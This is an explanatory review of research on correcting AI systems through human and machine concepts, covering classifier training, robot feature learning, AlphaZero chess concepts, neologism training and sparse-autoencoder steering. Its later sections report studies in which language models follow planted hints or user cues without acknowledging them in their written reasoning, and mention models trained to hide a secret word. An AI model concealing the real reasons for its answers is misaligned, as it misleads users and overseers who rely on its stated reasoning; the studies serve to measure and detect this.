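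Stretcu and colleagues had 14 users each train an image classifier for one concept, and compared these with classifiers that crowd workers trained by following the users' written instructions. For the seven harder concepts, 600 labels from the user worked better than 3,000 from the crowd. The users also labelled the test images, so the test measured agreement with each user's own meaning, which is what matters if that user will be making the corrections. Training a classifier took 24 minutes on average. At that rate, one person would need about 45 hours to train classifiers for all 112 bird concepts.

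Kambhampati and colleagues think crowd labels are good enough for everyday words, because people mostly agree on them. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, found more variation than that suggests. They asked 1,799 people questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. People repeated their own answers 88% of the time but agreed with another person only about half the time. Marti and colleagues estimate that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty distinguishable variants of meaning. The participants might still all pick out the same birds as finches, so this doesn't show that labels for "finch" would be unreliable. In a second experiment, nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful. An explanatory vocabulary that includes words like "graceful" is likely to have the chef's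 problem.

People also tended to expect about two-thirds of others to share their answer, even when hardly anyone did, so they may see little reason to check what a system means by a familiar word.

### Merging, splitting and redefining terms

Duplicate terms weaken corrections. If a list contains both "GNN" and "Graph Neural Nets", a reader who turns one down still gets papers because of the other. De Santis and colleagues convert each name into a vector and merge two names if their similarity is above 0.98, a strict threshold that should combine little besides near-synonyms. *Uncovering Semantic Hierarchies in Text-Attributed Graphs via Variational EM-based LLM-GNN Synergy* (2026) has a language model merge, remove or keep terms. The model's instructions suggest merging "LSTM applications" and "RNN models" into "Recurrent Neural Networks". An LSTM is one type of recurrent network, so after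 that merger a reader could no longer ask for fewer papers on LSTMs alone.

Broad terms have the opposite problem, because a user may agree with only part of what they cover. Wang and colleagues interviewed five content moderators and studied 20 of their definitions before designing a tool that splits such terms. It first divides a phrase into at most three parts, so "people exercising" becomes "people" and "exercises". A language model then suggests narrower concepts to include or exclude. For "healthy food", it might suggest including fresh fruit and excluding fried fast food. The user looks at sample images for each suggestion and decides whether to include, exclude or drop it.

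A term can also keep its name and change its meaning. Lam and colleagues describe a user who narrows a concept about conflicts so that it covers only ongoing ones. In their tool, policies refer to concepts, so the edit also changes which responses fall under each policy that uses that concept. This saves work if the user wanted all those policies to change, but could be an unpleasant surprise otherwise.

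### Accepting and rejecting links

Lage and Doshi-Velez's method revises a concept one piece at a time. It is intended for data such as medical records, where the model's features are hundreds of codes for diagnoses, drugs and procedures, but a doctor thinks in terms of conditions such as anxiety. Labelling patients would mean reading their records, so the doctor instead judges whether a code belongs to a concept. Earlier research found this much quicker than labelling whole cases.

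Each concept is a list of codes, and it counts as present if the patient has at least one of them. A weighted sum of the concepts then gives the prediction. The doctor starts each list with one code, for example "generalized anxiety" for the concept "anxiety". The program then repeats these steps:

1. It calculates how accurate the predictions would be if it added each untried code to the list, and keeps the top 5% of codes.
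2. From these, it picks the code the doctor seems most likely to accept, judging by how often each one appears in the same records as codes the doctor has already accepted or rejected.
3. The doctor accepts or rejects the code.
4. If the doctor accepts, the program adds the code and refits the weights. If not, the list stays the same, but the program uses the answer when choosing later proposals.

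With 989 codes, the first step leaves about 49 candidates. The drug lorazepam might be among them, and the doctor would probably accept it. "Other insomnia" might be there too, since it could help predict psychiatric outcomes, but the doctor would reject it because insomnia isn't anxiety. The first step alone would keep proposing useful codes that belong to other concepts, while the second alone would favour codes similar to those already on the list, even if they added nothing to the prediction.

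Lage and Doshi-Velez tested the method on restaurant reviews, where it predicted whether a restaurant was rated high or low, and on the records of 9,802 patients with depression, where it predicted who would be prescribed a certain type of antipsychotic. The program made ten proposals per concept. The table compares the method with one that asks for labels on whole cases, the topic model, and a random forest, a standard predictor that uses no concepts.

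| Method | Reviews: concepts | Reviews: rating | Patients: concepts | Patients: prescription |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting or rejecting links | 70.7% | 78.0% | 77.8% | 60.6% |
| Labelling cases | 61.2% | 75.3% | 59.8% | 58.1% |
| Topic model | 59.6% | 81.1% | 64.8% | 61.1% |
| Random forest | – | 93.5% | – | 67.0% |

The method matched the intended concepts best, but all the concept-based methods predicted worse than the random forest, especially on reviews. A program, rather than real doctors or diners, judged the method's proposals. It accepted exactly those on lists Lage had written of the right words or codes for each concept, with advice from a psychiatrist on the clinical ones. The study then measured the concepts' accuracy against the same lists, so the method could never gain a link that counted as wrong. Real users would be less consistent. Lage and Doshi-Velez also point out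 that a person might accept a link that seems right but makes the concept worse. For instance, a person might link "cozy" to pleasant ambience, but the method would then also count "not cozy" as pleasant.

Another comparison suggests that choosing links by meaning alone isn't enough. When the researchers added random words from the correct lists, the predictions of restaurant ratings never became as accurate as the method's, no matter how many words they added. Some words apparently fit the concept but made the predictions worse.

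The doctor still has to name every concept at the start. *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes a way for the program to suggest concepts too. An expert picks one from a varied selection, and the program then proposes others that would work well with it.

### When people revise a machine's proposals

People are more likely to adopt a proposed term if they can tell what it means. In *Towards Feature Engineering with Human and AI's Knowledge* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), 14 data scientists chose among model features suggested by people and by software. Given columns for height and weight, software might suggest the square root of height, while a person might suggest body mass index. The clarity of a feature's meaning strongly affected whether participants used it, and so did knowing whether a person or software had created it.

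Wang and colleagues went further and had people rewrite definitions drafted by a language model. After the user sorts the narrower concepts, their tool looks for borderline images, such as salads with creamy dressing, and groups them so that each batch raises one question. The user labels the images and can add a comment, for example that a light drizzle of cream is fine. A language model then writes several new versions of the definition, and the tool keeps the one that best fits all the user's labels so far. The user can edit the result by hand.

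Nine people without experience in content moderation each spent one session using this tool and another revising a definition by themselves, with an image search engine and the language model's definition to help. They worked on a different concept in each session, either "healthy food" or "paid to play" (clickbait that promises unrealistic rewards for online entertainment). The table shows the F1 scores of the resulting classifiers against each person's own labels.

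| Concept and method | Short description | Language model's definition | Person's revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to play, with the tool | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Paid to play, by hand | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Healthy food, with the tool | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Healthy food, by hand | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

People's revisions beat the language model's definition in all four rows, though only by 0.01 in the last. In that group, the short description already matched what people meant fairly well. The people working by hand had trouble finding cases that would test their definitions. One said, "sometimes I don't know what is the borderline for my definitions".

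Each row has only four or five people, and the starting scores for healthy food are very different, so the study can't reliably show how much better the tool is than working by hand. The participants also labelled the test images after spending 45 minutes refining their definitions, so some of the agreement may have come from people adopting the system's distinctions rather than the system learning theirs.

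## What if the model, the explanation or the person lacks the concept?

People who refine a definition of "healthy food" already know the phrase and have a model that can recognize the food. In other cases, the concept needed for a correction is missing from the model, the explanation or the person's vocabulary. Researchers have found ways to detect and fill each of these gaps, mostly in work on robots, video games, chess and language models.

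### A push the robot has no feature for

A robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee over a laptop, and its owner pushes the arm aside. The robot plans its path using features such as height above the table, but it has no feature for distance to the laptop. The push also happens to lower the arm slightly. An ordinary learning rule treats the push as a correction to the cup's height, so the robot carries the next cup lower but still over the laptop.

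Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, have the robot estimate whether any of its features could explain what the person did. The robot scores each path as

cost = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + …

where each Φ is the total of one feature along the path and each θ is its weight. It assumes that people tend to choose paths with low costs:

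P(path | θ, β) = exp(−β × cost of path) / Σ exp(−β × cost of each possible path)

β measures how closely people's choices follow the cost. Suppose there are two paths, with costs of 1 and 3. If β is 2, we expect people to choose the higher-cost path only 2% of the time, and if β is 0, half the time. Taking that path is therefore evidence that β is low, unless different weights would give the path a low cost.

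The robot doesn't know the weights either, so it updates its beliefs about both together:

new belief(θ, β) ∝ P(path | θ, β) × old belief(θ, β)

The method fixes the length of the weight vector θ at 1, because otherwise doubling θ and halving β would make no difference. If some set of weights explains the person's path, the robot's belief concentrates on those weights and a high β. If none does, the belief spreads across all the weights at the lowest values of β. The robot can treat this spread as a sign that a feature is missing, and then ask for help or ignore the input.

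This calculation is too slow while the arm is moving, so for pushes the robot uses a shortcut:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

Here u is the actual push and u\* is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. k is the number of dimensions a push can have, and λ reflects how much people want to avoid effort. Suppose k/2λ is 1, and the owner's sideways push has a strength of 5 but lowers the arm only as much as a downward push of strength 1 would. Then β̂ is 1/(25 − 1), or about 0.04. If the owner had lowered the arm by the same amount with a downward push of strength 1.1, β̂ would have been about 4.8. Pushing hard sideways is a very inefficient way to lower an arm, so the owner was probably not trying to lower it.

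The robot then learns from the push in proportion to p, its estimated probability that the known features explain it:

new θ = old θ − α × p × (Φ of the pushed path − Φ of the planned path)

where α sets the size of the step. With p near zero, the weights hardly change.

Twelve people tested this on a real robot arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. In the half of the tasks where the robot lacked the feature they had to correct, its behaviour ended up significantly closer to the target than with a rule that learned fully from every push. When the robot had the feature, the two methods did about equally well. In a questionnaire, participants' ratings of the methods differed significantly on unwanted changes but not on whether the robot had completed the task as they wished. This is to be expected, because ignoring a push stops the robot from learning the wrong thing but doesn't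 keep the cup upright.

A robot can be highly confident even when it lacks the feature a person cares about. In another experiment, 12 people guided the arm to keep the cup away from their bodies. The robot had features for efficiency, the table and the laptop, but none for people. From one starting position, its confidence was appropriately low. From another, some participants' paths also happened to avoid the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that the laptop mattered. Bobu and colleagues warn that such mistakes become more likely as a robot gains features, because more of them can fit a person's behaviour by accident.

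### Teaching the missing feature

Once the robot has detected a gap, it needs a different kind of input to fill it. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, use low confidence to start a short lesson:

1. The owner pushes the arm, and β̂ falls below a threshold.
2. The robot asks for several feature traces. In each trace, the person moves the arm from a place where the feature is strong, such as directly above the laptop, to a place where it no longer applies.
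3. A neural network learns to give each position a feature value φ between 0 and 1.
4. The robot adds the new feature with a weight of zero, returns to the original push, and uses it to update that weight.

The network learns from pairs of positions, s and s′, using the formula

P(s has more of the feature than s′) = exp φ(s) / (exp φ(s) + exp φ(s′))

Within a trace, each position should have more of the feature than every later one. All the starting points should have about the same value, and so should all the end points. Ten traces of 39 positions each therefore produce 7,410 pairs with an expected order and 90 pairs expected to be about equal, which is why so few traces can be enough.

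On a real robot arm, the team compared this method with one that learned from full demonstrations of the task. The missing feature in each of the three tasks was distance to the laptop, height above the table, or distance from a person. The method that used traces came closer to the true preferences with every amount of data tested, even though the demonstrations contained more positions on average. A demonstration has to convey both what matters and how much, and mostly shows good positions, while a trace isolates one feature and includes bad positions too.

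In a simulator, 12 people then taught the same three features with ten traces each. Their features were far better than untrained ones and not significantly worse than an expert's, although a study this small could easily miss a difference. Rewards built from these features also performed better than rewards learned from demonstrations an expert gave on the real arm. But an expert supplied the corrections that set the new features' weights, and the participants all had technical backgrounds and had been told which feature to teach. An owner who has just pushed the arm aside must work that out alone, and Bobu and colleagues doubt that people would know how to demonstrate something as abstract as comfort.

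The robot also needed help from its designers. When the network received both positions and orientations, it picked up accidental correlations between them, so they gave it only the kind of input each feature required.

Traces may not be the best way to learn a whole task. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) describes a method that uses no preset features. In tests where a simulated human taught a real robot, this method outperformed feature traces whenever at least one feature was missing, even though the traces method received ten traces for each missing feature. But traces give the robot a separate feature for the laptop, and a person can later change that feature's weight without teaching the task again.

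Later work makes the lessons more flexible. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) lets a person teach all the features one at a time before teaching the task. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) accepts traces made by moving objects, so the owner could move the laptop instead of the robot's arm.

A robot can also have the right feature but too little evidence about how much it matters, perhaps because the feature is hard to demonstrate. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) developed a system that detects such features, names them in plain language, and asks for demonstrations that address them. In simulation and in a user study with a real robot, the system recovered people's preferences significantly better with these targeted requests than with random ones.

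### When none of the listed terms fits

A system may compute everything it needs for a decision but have no word for the reason. Sreedharan and colleagues' method for explaining failed moves in Montezuma's Revenge can detect this. It discards any term that is false in any situation where the move works. If no terms are left, the system reports that its vocabulary is too small.

The method can also explain why a possible plan is a bad idea. Suppose the system's plan costs 20 points, and the user suggests attacking the skull instead of jumping over it. For each set of terms, the system works out a guaranteed minimum:

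minimum cost(terms, action) = lowest cost of the action in any sampled situation where the terms are true

It looks for the fewest terms needed to show that the user's plan costs more than 20. One term might be enough, as in "attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500". If the full list of terms can't show that the plan costs more than 20, the list is incomplete.

People seem to find such explanations useful when the right term exists. In a survey, 19 of 20 participants preferred an explanation that named the missing requirement to one that only showed which move had failed. For explanations about costs, the paper is inconsistent, reporting in one place that 16 of 20 preferred the version with terms and in another that 14 of 20 did.

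The system sometimes raises a false alarm. A few of the less accurate classifiers failed to recognise a term that was present, so the system discarded the correct explanation. The final version therefore treats the classifiers' outputs as uncertain evidence.

A missed alarm is harder to notice. Suppose the vocabulary has no term for the skull but does have "on the upper platform". Walking left fails on the lower level, where the skull is. If every sampled situation where walking left works happens to be on the upper platform, the system keeps that term and explains that the player can't walk left because the player isn't on the upper platform. The system would have given a warning if no terms had remained, but this explanation looks like any other, so the player has no obvious reason to question it. The player may then avoid the lower level even after the skull has gone.

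The system's confidence score may not help. To calculate it, Sreedharan and colleagues assume that irrelevant terms are no more common in situations where the move works than elsewhere. A term that stands in for the missing one violates this assumption, so it can get a high score. They checked the assumption in the Sokoban puzzle with the switch and found differences of less than two percentage points, so that puzzle contained no good stand-ins. In the robot experiment, distance to the laptop stood in well for distance to a person's body. More varied examples help in both cases because they are more likely to include one where the stand-in doesn't match the real reason.

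### Asking the user for a term

When the system detects that a term is missing, it could ask the user for more terms, but many might be irrelevant. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest highlighting the parts of the screen that seem to matter and asking for terms related to them. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes a more exact procedure. The system shows the user one situation where the move fails and one where it works, and asks for a condition that holds only in the second. The user might answer "no skull on the left". The system then shows more situations where the move works. If the user finds one where the condition doesn't hold, they suggest another condition. Otherwise, the system eventually has enough evidence to accept the term.

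The system still has to learn where the new term applies. *Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents* (Soni, Thakur and colleagues, 2022) presents PRESCA, a system that uses terms it already has to find useful examples. In the paper's version of Minecraft, an agent has to deliver a ladder, and the user wants it to stay out of a storage area. The agent processes images and has no term for that area, but it has the term "has broken ladder". The user tells PRESCA that the agent must be in the storage area before it can pick up the broken ladder.

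PRESCA looks for moments when "has broken ladder" changes from false to true. The agent was probably in the storage area just before each change, and probably at neighbouring moments too. Most other moments are probably negative examples, because PRESCA assumes that any one concept is rarely true. The user confirms or corrects these guesses, and PRESCA trains a classifier on the answers. If the agent spent only 2% of its time in the storage area, the user would have to label 50 random moments on average to find one positive example.

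The agent then learns to complete the task without entering the area, and the term stays in the vocabulary for later users. To use this shortcut, the user has to understand the task well enough to connect the new term to an old one, unless the system already has a model of how the task works.

Both procedures assume that the user has the concept and only needs to supply it. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* notes that if the user also lacks it, the system would have to teach the concept and perhaps invent a name for it.

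### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, so it may have formed concepts that people lack. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) looked for such concepts and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

They searched for each concept as a direction in the program's internal numbers, like the direction for "funny" in the film recommender, but without any labels from people. AlphaZero compares many possible continuations before it moves. The team took the line it preferred and several worse ones, and looked for the smallest vector v that satisfied

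v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the program's internal numbers at step t of the preferred line and a worse line. A direction that consistently separates the two may represent the reason for the choice. "Smallest" here means having the lowest sum of absolute values, which favours vectors with few non-zero entries.

Many of these directions were useless or already familiar, so the team filtered them in two ways. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it. They kept a concept only if, before this training, the student chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions. That requirement alone eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The team also checked that training on the concept's positions helped the student more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

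To test for novelty, the researchers compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from games between people. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its vector more accurately from AlphaZero's positions than from the human ones, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Passing this test is evidence that human games don't express a concept as well as AlphaZero's do, but a strong player might still recognise it.

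Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The table shows how often they chose AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before studying the solutions | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Together, the four players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before and 24 of 52 after. All four improved, though the fourth solved only one more puzzle. The later puzzles may have been easier. Because no comparison group studied unrelated AlphaZero positions, we also can't rule out that the players got better at guessing AlphaZero's moves in general without learning the particular concepts. The earlier test on the student program did include this comparison.

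The players' comments give some evidence of real learning. One concept was to improve one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's, often in ways that break familiar rules. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a pawn move and then retreated it, because the weakness this created would later justify giving up the queen. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the first four puzzles and two of the last four. Another concept, which valued space above material, didn't transfer, and a player chose the right move before the lesson and a wrong one afterwards. Players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but then rejected it, perhaps out of habit.

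None of these concepts had a name. Schut and colleagues avoided the problem by relying on the grandmasters' ability to generalise from examples. They described the concepts only by their links to known ones such as "space" and "recapture". A player who had learned one of the new concepts could recognise it on the board but couldn't ask a chess program to use it less.

### The case for new words

Hewitt and colleagues argue that people will need new words, or neologisms, to understand and control AI systems, because a word lets people refer to a complicated idea briefly and combine it with others. They also think a new word protects against assuming that a unit called "sentiment" matches the human idea, since an unfamiliar name reminds researchers that they still have to find out what it means.

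Hewitt and colleagues consider several objections. One is that human and machine concepts will converge as models improve. They reply that systems with superhuman abilities will probably widen the gap, because they can do things that people don't yet know how to do. Another objection is that ordinary language can already describe anything, given enough words. They accept that this may be true, but ask the reader to imagine describing a house every time instead of saying "house". This is a good argument for naming concepts that come up often, though one sentence was enough for the bishop move above.

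Hewitt and colleagues doubt that a complete map of a model's internal workings would be practical for large models or that people would understand it. They point out that scientists have mapped every connection in a worm's nervous system without fully understanding the worm. They think a useful word should be general enough to apply in many situations and specific enough to be informative.

They acknowledge that a name doesn't provide understanding by itself. People can refer to a concept before they understand it, but they still have to learn it.

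### Training one new word

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to add a new word to a language model. The model represents each word, or piece of a word, with a list of numbers called an embedding. Neologism learning adds an embedding for the new word and trains only that embedding, so the model behaves exactly as before unless the new word appears in the prompt.

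The new embedding starts as a copy of the embedding for an unrelated word, such as "accurate". Each training example contains a question followed by "Give me a … answer", with the new word in the gap. It also contains one answer that has the desired property and one ordinary answer that doesn't. Training looks for

the embedding E that minimises the average of loss(prompt, desired answer, ordinary answer)

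One part of the loss falls as the desired answer becomes more likely relative to the ordinary one. The other falls as the desired answer becomes more likely than it was before training.

The team tested seven properties on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model, using 2,100 training examples for each. They measured how much of the gap between ordinary answers and training answers the new word closed:

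score = (result with the word − ordinary result) / (training result − ordinary result)

A score of 100% means the word worked as well as the training examples. The researchers also asked the model what each new word meant. In one version, a second model turned the first model's replies to 12 questions into a written instruction. In another, the first model listed synonyms. The researchers then replaced the new word with the instruction or a synonym to see whether the effect remained.

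| Property | New word | Model's description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

The new words worked well for everything except long answers. The model often described the words accurately without being trained to. Replacing a word with its description is a useful check, because a description that only sounds right won't reproduce the behaviour. The description of the word for frequent use of "like" mostly failed this check.

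### Words that steer the model but puzzle people

Some of the synonyms made little sense to people, and Hewitt and colleagues call these machine-only synonyms. When they asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word it had been taught for one-sentence answers, one of its suggestions was "lack". Asking Gemma to "Give me a lack answer" then cut its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request also worked on Gemini-2.5-Flash, a larger model that had not been trained on the new word, and cut its median answer from 37 sentences to 4.

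Asking Gemma for a "record" answer had no effect, so not every odd request shortens its answers. Some synonyms may describe the word the embedding started from. The word for short answers started as "accurate", and its synonyms were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". The word for frequent use of "like" started as "single", and the model offered "solitary", "lone" and "isolated", which had almost no effect. The synonyms are therefore a poor guide to what the model has learned unless someone tests each one.

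Machine-only synonyms are a problem for explanations in familiar words. If a system gave "lack" as a reason for an answer, a reader would probably think that something was missing, not that the answer was meant to be brief. The explanation would mislead the reader even if it were faithful, in the sense that the word affects the output.

Nearly all the trained words stood for properties that people can already name, so training them taught the model human concepts rather than teaching people the model's concepts. One exception was a word for answers that a Gemini model rated as more probable than a reference answer. The team trained it together with words for short answers and for answers containing more numbers. The word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% for a prompt with five examples instead. When the team asked for all three properties at once, the new words scored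 0.48 and the examples 0.39, where 1 would mean that every answer had every property. For short answers alone, examples worked better, at 92% compared with 74%.

The word for probable answers lets people ask for a property they have no clear idea of. To use the word for corrections, they would also need to recognise when an answer has too much or too little of that property. The experiment measured only whether the model responded to the word, not whether people could learn its meaning, as the grandmasters had to learn AlphaZero's concepts.

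## Can language models be corrected through their internal features?

A person who wants shorter answers from a language model can usually get them by typing "be brief". Feedback in the model's own concepts therefore has to add something that plain words don't. It might do so when users can see that an answer is wrong but not what caused the mistake.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked Google's model Gemma-3-27B to explain a short script. The model wrote that the call randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 9, though it actually returns 2 to 11. The function's two parameters were named "max" and "min", and the model made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30. A user could easily tell the model that the range was wrong, but would be unlikely to think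 of telling it to ignore the names.

### Stated reasons and operative ones

The obvious way to learn a model's reasons is to ask for them. Many current models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. To check these accounts, researchers plant a hint in a question, such as "the answer is 4" in a trigonometry problem. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint was one of its actual reasons, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions it.

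*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites tests from 2025 in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. It then tests 12 models with publicly available parameters, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. These models acknowledged the hints between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, so the earlier figures don't hold for reasoning models in general. The rates also depend on the grading, since three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers, which are all that many users read.

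Correcting a written step may also have no effect. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes cases where a model makes a mistake in its written reasoning but still gives the right answer, so some other computation must have produced the answer.

An assistant that reads a user's email can pick up preferences nobody has typed into the chat. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues …*, gave 15 models hints about a user's views, for example on politics. The cue appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, and either as a summary or as raw material such as emails. The main measure was

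unrecorded adoption = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records the decision)

Unrecorded adoption is the share of answers that follow a cue without the reasoning recording the decision to follow it. If half the answers follow the cue and the reasoning records the decision in 60% of those, unrecorded adoption is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. In all 15 models, it was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for cues from tools than for cues in the user's message. Telling the models to attribute information to its source narrowed this gap in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the reasoning recorded less about cues in the user's message. The measure shows whether the reasoning records a decision to follow the cue, but doesn't prove that the cue caused the answer.

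A model's internal numbers may hold information that its stated reasons omit. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained simple classifiers on these numbers (*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, 2026). Before the model had written any reasoning, the classifiers predicted whether it would use a hint as well as a language model that read the complete reasoning did. But the researchers had planted the hints and knew what to look for. A user who doesn't know what influenced the model's answer needs a method that finds concepts without being told which ones to look for.

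### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers for every word or piece of a word. A single number usually helps represent many unrelated concepts, because the model represents more concepts than the list has numbers. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network used to provide controls for recommenders, is meant to separate these concepts by turning the list into a much larger set of features.

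Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the calculation:

z = σ(x W_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = z W_dec + b_dec

Here x is the model's list of numbers, z holds the strength of each feature, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x from those features. The function σ sets any feature below its threshold to zero. Each row of W_dec is one feature's direction, and the b terms are learned constants. Training minimises

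loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × number of active features

The first part penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises the number of features used. Some versions replace this count with another way of keeping most features at zero.

Suppose a layer has only two numbers, x = (2.5, 0.4), and the autoencoder has three features, each with a threshold of 2. To keep the arithmetic simple, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, and the constants are zero.

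| Feature | Direction | Reading | Strength after threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball | (1, 0) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Recipes | (0, 1) | 0.4 | 0 |
| Statistics | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.82 | 0 |

The reconstruction is (2.5, 0), which leaves out the 0.4. If λ is 0.2, the loss is 0.4² + 0.2 = 0.36. Adding 0.4 of "recipes" would make the reconstruction perfect, but the penalty for two active features would raise the loss to 0.4, so training favours using one feature.

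A language model usually supplies the labels afterwards, as GPT-4.1 did for image features. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features to the tags that users had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A feature gets the label "baseball" if it is active in posts with that tag and mostly inactive in others.

To raise or lower a feature, which researchers call steering, the system changes the feature's strength and puts the result back into the model:

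new x = reconstruction from the edited features + (x − x̂)

The last term adds back whatever the autoencoder missed. If a user raises "baseball" to 8, the new list is (8, 0) + (0, 0.4) = (8, 0.4). Setting "baseball" to zero gives (0, 0.4). The rest of the model computes from the new list, so the edit can change the answer. Unlike an edit to Semantic Sanity's simple imitation, this edit acts on the model itself.

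The edit can also affect other concepts. Setting "baseball" to 8 raises the reading for "statistics" from 1.82 to 0.6 × 8 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 5.12, well above its threshold, so later layers may respond as if the text were about statistics too. When there are more features than numbers, their directions can't all be at right angles, so some overlap is unavoidable.

### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

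*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with ordinary ways of changing a model's behaviour. It used 500 concepts for each of four combinations of model and layer, from two versions of Google's Gemma 2. Each method had to bring a given concept into answers to unrelated requests. A language model gave every answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the request and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is pulled towards the lowest score. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and any zero makes the overall score zero.

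| Method | What it changes | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Text placed before the request | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Internal numbers, through a small trained edit | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model only) | All the model's parameters | 0.676 |
| LoRA | A small set of added parameters | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | One direction, trained on examples | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | One direction, averaged from examples | 0.239 |
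| Sparse autoencoder | One existing feature | 0.165 |

The autoencoder was at a disadvantage because its features were learned without labelled examples of each concept, which the fine-tuned methods had. Wu and colleagues also tried using such examples to pick the best feature for each concept. This raised the AUROC for detecting concepts from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse, at 0.157, since a feature that detects baseball in a text isn't necessarily one that makes the model write about it.

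With every steering method, pushing a concept more strongly also made the answers follow the request less well. A user who turned "baseball" up far enough might get an answer about baseball that didn't help with the original question.

Wu and colleagues attribute part of the poor result to the automatic labels, which often described particular words and missed broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen's results support this. With features matched to Stack Exchange tags, steering came close to LoRA's score on several forums, though it remained below prompting. Prompting also improved with the new labels, perhaps because a tag such as "baseball" is easier to follow than a long automatic description. But the researchers checked how strongly the features affected the output and kept at most the 50 best matches from each set of posts. Their results show that well-chosen features can steer a model, but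 they don't show that users could find a suitable feature for any concept.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports another improvement, from combining features with similar representations instead of choosing them by statistical measures alone. But Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled" damage to the model and consider it less useful in products than in research. Prompting is still the better choice for requests that people can put into words.

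### Can features show the user what to correct?

The user with the wrong number range had a different problem, since they didn't know what to ask for. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether reading a model's features helps to identify the causes of unexpected behaviour. Their automated system, CHIVE, looks for such behaviour in a model's responses to real users' prompts. It then runs 5 to 15 experiments on each case, editing the prompt and measuring how often the behaviour occurs. An edit counted as a cause if it changed that rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as irrelevant if the change was no more than 15 points.

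The researchers then gave another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. In some versions, Opus could query a tool that read the first model's internal numbers up to five times. One tool was a sparse autoencoder, another answered questions about the numbers, and a third described them in prose. Opus predicted no better with any of these tools than by reading the conversation alone. The result was the same for two target models and for predictors from three companies.

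The tools usually detected both the concept in the edit and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. The prose tool explicitly identified the concept as the cause of the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. In the number-range example, a list of active features might include "parameter names" and "numerical ranges" without showing that the first had led to the mistake in the second.

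Earlier tests were more encouraging, but they used models that researchers had trained to hide something, such as a secret word. The hidden concept stood out because it wasn't in the prompt. In ordinary use, the cause of a model's behavior is often already in the prompt, so finding it among the active features doesn't help much.

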